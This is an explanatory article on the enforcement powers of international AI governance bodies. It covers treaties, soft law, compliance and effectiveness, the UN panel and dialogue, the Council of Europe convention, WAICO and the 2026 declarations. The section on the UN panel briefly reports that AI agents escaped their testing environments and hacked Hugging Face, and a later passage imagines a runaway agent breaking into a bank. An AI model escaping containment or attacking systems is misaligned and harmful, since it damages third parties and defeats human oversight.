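# Enforcement powers of international AI governance bodies: binding rules, recommendations and the capture of advisory bodies

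## The range of powers from advising to enforcing

International AI governance bodies are the organisations, expert panels and recurring meetings through which governments deal jointly with artificial intelligence. Most existing bodies bring officials together, review research or publish advice, as the UN's scientific panel on AI does. Proposed bodies would have stronger powers, up to inspecting AI developers and penalising governments that break the rules. These are enforcement powers, meaning powers to find breaches of a rule and attach consequences to them. Enforcement between countries differs from enforcement within one because no legislature or police force has authority over states, and because the companies that build AI do not sign treaties.

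### Why states must agree first

A binding rule in international affairs is one that a state has a legal duty to follow, usually because it agreed to do so by treaty. International rules come out of bargains among formally equal states. With few exceptions, a state has to consent before a rule can bind it, as Raustiala explains in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). Inside a country, by contrast, a majority can impose a speed limit on drivers who voted against it.

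Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, notes that even a unanimous UN General Assembly resolution on a question of law does not bind states generally. An older and starker version of this idea is that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned that way in 1927, when it let Turkey try a French ship's officer after a collision at sea because it found no rule against the trial. By that reasoning, a government that has joined no AI treaty owes other governments few duties specific to AI, though general international law, such as the law on human rights or the use of force, still covers what it does with the technology.

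The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party to a treaty as a state that has consented to be bound by it and for which it is in force. Under Articles 26 and 27, a party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. Two kinds of rules bind states without their explicit consent. A few peremptory norms bind every state regardless of what it has signed, and customary law, which grows out of general practice, binds states that did not object while it was forming. Neither is likely to do much to govern AI soon, because practice in this area is new and governments disagree about it.

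These powers apply to states, but companies train nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Suppose a treaty obliges its parties to require a safety test before the release of any frontier model. A government that ratifies it must get a law through its legislature. A regulator must then order the developer to run the test, and a court must be ready to fine a developer that refuses. Raustiala calls this work implementation. The national authorities that do it (regulators, ministries and courts) normally hold the only direct legal power over the company. If the legislature never passes the law, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the company has not broken any rule.

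An international body has even less power over a developer in a country outside the treaty. Other governments can sometimes still influence that developer, for instance through export controls on the chips it needs. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists this kind of unilateral action as an alternative to creating new international institutions.

Some international law applies to firms directly. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, prohibited price-fixing agreements between firms, and the Community had a court and a commission with authority to apply the ban. Few international bodies have similar authority over firms.

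### Hard law, soft law and what lies between

Lawyers commonly divide international norms into hard law, which is binding, and soft law, which lacks full legal force but is meant to guide conduct. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* (Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen) uses "soft law" for non-binding principles, codes and standards on AI, and extends it to things like the conditions insurers attach to a policy. A recommendation, meaning advice or a standard that creates no legal duty to comply, is a clear example of soft law.

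Scholars disagree about whether the split is that clean. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe legal positivists for whom a norm either binds or is not law. Constructivists, who study how norms form through interaction, answer that even domestic statutes vary so much in their effect on conduct that the two-way division is an illusion. Shaffer and Pollack themselves prefer a scale, and the one they use is by now the standard reference. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a group that included the political scientist Duncan Snidal, measure a rule along three dimensions:

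- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds, so that others can judge conduct under the rules and procedures of international law.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the wording settles what conduct the rule requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and sometimes to make further rules.

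Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. But a rule can be high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, has moderately precise terms but no legal force, and its signatories ruled out registering it with the UN as a treaty. The Treaty of Rome's competition rules were mostly vague, but European judges and officials had the authority to work out the details and over time produced a rich body of law.

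The mix can also change over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. It bound its parties, but mostly in general language that encouraged action rather than requiring it. The Montreal Protocol added precise duties two years later.

The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. Abbott and colleagues observe that states usually interpret such a rule for themselves when no court or agency has authority. If a strong body exists, vagueness gives it power. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. An AI treaty with a duty to "manage serious risks" would constrain governments far more if an international tribunal decided what the phrase meant than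 if each government decided for itself.

Drafters can also weaken an obligation while keeping it formally binding. The International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI treaty between military rivals would probably include a similar clause.

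### A ladder of powers

The three dimensions describe rules, but a body also has powers, which can be roughly ordered by strength. Abbott and colleagues sketch a scale for rule-making and implementation that runs from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations and centralised enforcement. Seven levels cover most of what people have in mind for AI.

| Power | What the body may do | Whose cooperation it needs |
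|---|---|---|
| Convene | Call governments, companies and researchers together and set an agenda | Governments that will attend |
| Assess evidence | Review research and publish findings on capabilities and risks | Independent experts, and developers that hold unpublished results |
| Recommend | Advise governments or companies on a course of action | Officials, legislators or managers who will act on the advice |
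| Set standards | Write norms specific enough for someone to test against | Technical experts to draft them, and regulators, customers or insurers to demand them |
| Inspect | Examine records, sites or models to check whether a party keeps its promises | The host government for entry, and the developer for access |
| Certify or license | Attest that a model, company or country meets a standard, or grant a permission that the law requires | National authorities that give the certificate or licence its effect |
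| Penalise | Suspend membership rights, withhold benefits, impose fines or authorise members to retaliate | Members that will carry out the measure, and national courts where it touches private property |

Assessing evidence is one of the lower powers, but a body with no authority over AI developers can still need their goodwill to do it. Wallach and colleagues complain that policymakers either work without information or depend largely on research by the corporations leading the deployment of AI, whose first duty is to their shareholders. *International AI Institutions* reports a related objection to copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: climate scientists have rich data, whereas people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

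Standards work best when everyone gains by doing what everyone else does. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards, issue many of their technical rules as recommendations in such situations. A common format for reporting AI incidents might spread the same way. A costly safety test is different because a developer that skips it can release sooner. Without enforcement, a standard requiring the test gives careful developers a reason to resent those that skip it, and perhaps to skip it themselves.

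Inspectors use visits, measurements or records to verify whether a party is doing what it promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model. Finding a breach is different from acting on it, so inspecting and penalising are separate powers, often held by separate bodies.

Certification can be voluntary, whereas licensing is meaningful only if an authority can stop developers that lack a licence. An AI developer might seek a certificate to please customers, and the certifier needs no treaty to issue it. Wallach and colleagues make a similar distinction. They discuss a governance framework with five components, including tools for certifying that organisations conform to standards, and hold that only the body with limited enforcement powers needs an international treaty.

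Even the international bodies with the strongest powers seldom enforce their decisions themselves. The UN Security Council was an exception when it imposed inspections, weapons destruction and compensation on Iraq. The World Trade Organization is more typical. It authorises a member harmed by a breach to withdraw equivalent trade concessions from the offender. A small country that wins the right to retaliate against a large one may find that doing so would mostly hurt itself.

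None of these levels of power corresponds neatly to legal force. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment began as internal documents, but they become legally binding when the Bank writes them into a loan agreement, and a government that needs the loan has strong reason to accept them. By contrast, a state can break a treaty duty with almost no consequences if no other state pursues the breach. Legal force concerns whether a duty exists, while the consequences for a government or company that ignores it depend on money, reputation and market access as well as on law. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude effects from their definition because including them would make it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more compliance.

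### Citation, compliance and effectiveness

Asking that question properly requires defining success. The easiest thing to count is how often speeches, laws or articles cite a report or rule, but a citation may be only for show. Uptake, the use of advice in a decision, is much harder to observe. Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the rule or report causes. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, puts this last test in legal terms by asking whether the state would have behaved differently but for the law.

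In Norland, an invented country, developers release ten frontier models a year. A national law already requires an independent safety test for each, and all ten get one. An international body then publishes a report in favour of such tests, and Norland's technology minister quotes it in three speeches. A year later a treaty makes the tests compulsory, and Norland ratifies it. Norland complies perfectly, but the treaty has no effect there because all ten models would have gone through the same tests without it.

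In a second version of the example, Norland had no testing law and its developers tested no models before the treaty. Afterwards they test four out of ten. Norland breaches the treaty on the other six, yet the treaty has had more effect there than in the first version.

Treaties often require little more than what governments are already doing. Raustiala recounts that for most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set total catch quotas at roughly the level of the industry's demand. Compliance looked nearly perfect (evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures), but the quotas changed almost nothing. Meyer gives the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified. There is reason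 to expect more such treaties, because governments write the treaties they must comply with, and the safest way to ensure compliance is to promise what they are already doing.

The international lawyer Louis Henkin famously remarked that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. This is somewhat less impressive because, as Raustiala points out, it could be true of a body of law that merely mirrored existing behaviour.

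A treaty that has no effect today may still have one later. If Norland's next government wanted to repeal the testing law but held back because of the treaty, the treaty would begin to have an effect then. Raustiala warns against judging compliance at a single moment for a similar reason: economic collapse brought former Soviet states into line with many environmental treaties, and he expected breaches once their factories recovered.

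A rule can do some good even if it is often broken. Los Angeles has struggled for decades to meet federal air quality standards, but the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated sixty or fewer in 1999. Other factors may have contributed, but the Clean Air Act very probably helped. Meyer argues that some governments even join treaties knowing they will fall short, because the shortfall gives reformers at home grounds to demand change. He also thinks that many disputes over compliance are negotiations about what a vague rule should mean from now on. That argument seems strongest for human rights and environmental treaties, where improvement can be gradual. It would be less reassuring if the breach were the release of one very dangerous model.

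Telling these situations apart requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Occasionally a change in the law makes this possible. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months, most of them from out of state. The old limit had evidently restrained a small group of drivers and made little difference to everyone else. Usually, though, analysts have to estimate what would have happened. For AI, this makes it valuable to have records of which tests developers ran, and on which models, before a rule came into force. Without those records, a later count of safety tests can show whether developers comply, but not whether they do so because of the rule.

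## What existing international AI bodies are allowed to do

Most international bodies that deal with AI today have only weaker enforcement powers. The European Union can bind companies directly through its AI Act, but no body with a wider membership can. The first binding AI treaty open to countries around the world needs five ratifications to take effect and had one as of June 2026. In the autumn of 2026, national leaders, company heads and the UN Secretary-General called for stronger international powers, but none of their declarations authorised an international body to inspect a developer or penalise a government.

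| Body or instrument | Legal basis | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Assess evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Convene |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Non-binding recommendation, 2019 | Recommend |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Non-binding recommendation, 2021 | Recommend |
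| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Informal cooperation between government institutes | Compare testing methods, a step towards common standards |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty, open for signature since 2024 | Review national reports and recommend |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, signed in July 2026 | Convene, and arrange training and joint projects |

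### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its two main AI bodies on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, along with thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On an ordinary reading, the panel may report that a type of safety test misses dangerous behaviour and compare how different policies have worked, but may not tell governments which to adopt.

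The panel's mandate also covers only existing research, not new tests of models, and gives it no right to demand data from governments or developers. The General Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI. The UN secretariat must support them within its existing resources, though donors may add voluntary contributions.

The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the governments in the General Assembly appoint them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

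The panel has reached strong conclusions despite the ban on prescription. In the preliminary report that the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, ahead of a full report in 2027, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September it published a brief on a swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) covers the episode. The brief came two months after the incident, which is quick for the UN, but the panel could only describe what had happened. It had no authority to demand OpenAI's records or order the company to change its tests.

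The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has even less formal power. The General Assembly set it up as a "platform to discuss international cooperation" that meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its main written product is a summary by two co-chairs. More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*). Bringing in these countries is probably the Dialogue's main contribution so far, because a treaty needs ratifications and governments that have never discussed a subject are unlikely to ratify one quickly.

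The panel and the Dialogue could each gain powers when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to create them. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies' terms of reference during that review, in its session that opens in September 2027. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review.

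Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the review might give them "more teeth" to work on norms and principles. They could then make recommendations, or perhaps set standards, which are still much weaker powers than inspection. Member states can also propose a new AI resolution without waiting for the review. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which suggests that governments find it fairly easy to agree on bodies that cannot give them orders.

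### Recommendations and shared tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental document on AI in 2019 and later revised it. All its members and eight other countries have endorsed it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a political commitment to make best efforts. The G20 group of large economies based its AI principles on the OECD's.

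In 2021, 193 countries adopted a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO's members asked one another to apply it voluntarily, through legislation or other measures. The UNESCO and OECD recommendations are both addressed to governments, but UNESCO's also offers ethical guidance to companies.

Golpayegani and colleagues argue that such documents had limited practical effect because they were not binding. This is plausible, but their research cannot establish it, because they compared the themes of 13 documents and did not study what governments or companies did after reading them.

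The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that test AI systems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It is not based on a treaty. The network can help its members test in the same way, which matters for verification. If two institutes test the same model for its ability to assist a cyberattack, but one gives it better tools and more attempts, they may reach opposite conclusions. The developer could then dismiss the unfavourable result as a product of the method.

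Common methods would remove that excuse, but an institute that wants to examine an unreleased model would still need either a national law that entitles it to access or the developer's consent.

Some UN agencies have added advisory groups. The International Telecommunication Union, which works on technical standards, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. The commission has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI at its first meeting.

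### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties would be legally required to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe may join, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay are among those that have signed.

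The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first ratification of its AI convention, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later, when the convention still had only one ratification. All G7 members, including the United States, have signed.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the convention would enter into force on 1 May. Until then it has no parties in the sense of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and the signatures on it show intention more than obligation.

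Even once in force, the convention would leave governments a lot of discretion. It does not cover national defence. Its rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures against the risks. Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. On the three-part scale of Abbott and colleagues, the convention would score high on obligation but much lower on precision.

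The convention also delegates little authority. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the governments that have joined, within two years and periodically afterwards. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must also set up or designate an independent national body to oversee compliance. If that body were weak, other governments could raise the matter at the conference and recommend improvements, but the convention provides for no international inspectors, court or fines.

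### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and most of the 37 members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

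The fullest English account of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. It describes a Council that makes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out, and working groups that the Council may create. WAICO's priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN's role in AI governance. The account mentions no compliance clause, inspections, complaint procedure or penalties.

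WAICO is based on a treaty, which gives it a stronger formal basis than the UN panel or the network of testing institutes. But a treaty that creates an organisation may contain very little about how its members should govern AI. A country can join WAICO, send officials to its courses and take part in its working groups without accepting any rule on testing frontier models.

Its influence is more likely to come through the supply of training and AI systems. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. A ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and buys its AI systems from Chinese suppliers may well adopt the technical standards that come with them, even if no agreement requires it.

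Some countries work with both China and the West on AI governance. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, and their presidents also signed the most ambitious of the autumn's declarations, which Nordic leaders published.

### The September call and the Security Council

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland and their allies issued a joint statement, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, include the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No one signed for the United States or China, or at that stage for France, Japan or the United Kingdom.

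The Call asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. This wording is more cautious than the demand for binding oversight that press reports described. Setting standards and convening states are familiar powers, but "enable verification" is vaguer. It might mean sending inspectors to a developer, or only publishing test methods for national institutes to use. The Call does not mention licences, penalties or a treaty.

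The Call uses the word "mandatory" once, when it asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It does not name an authority that would make the tests mandatory. A company can require its own staff to run tests, but it can also drop that requirement. The Call's strongest demand therefore depends on national legislation, and its international proposal remains something to explore.

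Two days later France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Unlike all the bodies above, the Security Council can already impose binding duties on every UN member when it acts to protect international peace and security. France argued that AI falls within this power because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. But the September meeting was a briefing, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

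Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the invited speakers wanted. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked in July, suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents do.

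Of the four, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest toward enforcement. He proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let governments verify that others were keeping their commitments. None of the four is reported to have proposed an international penalty.

### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation says China responded with the opposite position.

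Kratsios objected to international authority over AI, but the United States has continued to discuss AI with other governments. Before the current administration, it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe's convention and helped found the network of testing institutes. President Donald Trump has preferred arrangements with companies and individual governments. In September he gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

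Some people who want more international cooperation would also keep most rules national. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle whatever they can nationally and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. Her example is a shared system for detecting and reporting AI incidents, so that each country doesn't have to build its own. The disagreement with Washington is therefore about how many problems need an international response, and whether international bodies need any authority to deal with them.

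American opposition matters more than most countries' because so many frontier developers are in the United States. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, said that the brakes are in the hands of a few AI companies and the governments that host them. An international institution without the United States as a member could set standards and test the models it could obtain, but it could not enter an American laboratory.

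### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) places the next round in November but gives no exact date.

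The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither country had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

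Those gaps make it hard to treat the channel as a rule. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into an American bank, a prompt warning from Beijing could help the bank contain the damage and stop Washington from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But if Beijing waited two weeks, American officials could not point to a published threshold or deadline that China had violated. The channel may still be valuable in a crisis, particularly since almost any serious agreement on frontier AI would need both governments' consent.

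Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an aggregator's summary, mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not list any. It adds that Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The presidents evidently discussed AI, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the separate round of the AI dialogue planned for November.

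### Paris and Bridgetown

Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign that day.

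Companies are useful signatories because they can change their own conduct without waiting for a legislature. The developers promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is one of the more concrete promises of the autumn, although developers cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. The developers were more guarded about outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices. This wording lets a company argue that the access it already gives evaluators is enough.

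The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The force of this commitment varies by country. The declaration adds a public promise to an existing duty where a regulator has set a demanding standard, but requires nothing where no standard exists. Internationally, the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. They gave the network of testing institutes a role in making methods and results more comparable.

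By 23 November President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories of what he called the Paris Call for AI Security, apparently the same declaration. Speaking by video to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. The declaration's legal status would stay the same, but a developer that refused could lose customers. The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, similarly wanted governments to make the ability to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of sale.

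Governments already control market access and procurement, but these powers work best for large buyers. The European Union could impose a real cost on a developer by turning it away, whereas Barbados would probably need to bargain together with other countries.

At the end of the summit, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to carry these out. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more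 in AI capacity in the Global South.

Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council the next day. He told its members that they needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, and that the companies themselves must be accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in the same speech. He is not reported to have used that phrase for the general framework, which could therefore become a treaty, a set of recommendations or something in between.

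A Secretary-General can propose such a framework but cannot make governments negotiate it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His deadline is November 2027, about two months after the General Assembly opens the session in which members may revise the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

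## How a rule comes to bind states

Governments can make Guterres's framework, or any other rule, binding on themselves through four main routes: an ordinary treaty, a framework convention with later protocols, a rule that binds every member that does not object in time, and a voluntary standard that gains legal force through another treaty. The UN Security Council can also impose duties directly. The route affects who has to agree, how long the process takes and how easily a state can get out.

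### Ordinary treaties

Negotiators settle a text, and governments then adopt it by consensus or by a vote, but adoption alone does not bind any state. A state that signs usually promises only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can keep the country out. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force, but only for the states that have ratified it.

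The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, went through these steps fairly quickly. Governments adopted it in June 2023. It passed the 60 ratifications it needed in September 2025, so it was due to enter into force in January 2026, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*. That is 31 months after adoption, but UN members had started work on the subject in 2004.

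The simplest way for a state to avoid a treaty's obligations is not to ratify it. A state can also ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. For example, a government might join a treaty on AI testing but exempt models built for its intelligence services. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose.

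A state can usually withdraw from a treaty after a notice period. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines requires six months, and a state at war when the notice runs out must wait until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 because they feared Russia, which had never joined, and all five had left by February 2026. The length of the notice would matter a lot in an AI treaty, because with only three months' notice, a government could announce its withdrawal while a developer was already training a prohibited model.

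### Framework conventions and protocols

The climate convention is the best-known case of governments agreeing on aims first and detailed duties later. Formal talks began in early 1991, governments adopted the convention in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. It required parties to report on their emissions but set no binding numerical limits. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, added limits for developed countries. It entered into force in 2005, and the limits first applied in 2008, seventeen years after the talks began.

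Each protocol is a new treaty, so a state can accept a convention and refuse its protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada ratified both and left the protocol in 2012.

Kyoto also had an unusual condition for entry into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This reassured governments that they would not have to cut emissions while most large emitters stayed out. But once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which gave Moscow a lot of bargaining power. An AI protocol could set a similar condition based on computing power, but the United States could then probably block it alone.

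Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised this route at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He said governments should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to halt AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake, but he wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. He also suggested that an international institution might set common technical standards. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye similarly called for a common legal framework.

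Balakrishnan's suggestion is still far from a draft treaty. At an Asia Society event the day before, he asked whether the world needed a UN convention on AI. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as examples. These are very different models. The law of the sea convention settled most of its subject in one large package, which took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force.

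Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) favours a framework convention because duties could grow as governments come to agree on more. The climate record suggests this could be slow. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the delay by pairing the convention with an early protocol on public safety and security. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, with the aim of applying it to everyone eventually. Binding duties would come sooner, but negotiators would have to settle some of the hardest questions at the start, and much of a framework convention's appeal is that it postpones them.

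### Rules that bind unless a state objects

The World Health Organization (WHO) can make binding rules without waiting for each member to ratify them. Article 21 of the WHO constitution lets the World Health Assembly, where every member has one vote, adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine, diagnostic standards and the safety of medicines in international trade. Under Article 22, these regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, so not responding counts as consent.

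The main example is the International Health Regulations, which set out how countries must detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. They have 196 parties, including all 194 WHO members, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The Assembly adopted the current version on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. Governments had 18 months to reject it. Under Article 59, reproduced in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, a late rejection has no effect.

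Amendments follow the same procedure. The WHO notified governments of one set on 31 May 2022, gave them until 1 December 2023 to object, and brought it into force on 31 May 2024. That set shortened the timetable for later amendments to ten months for objections and twelve months for entry into force.

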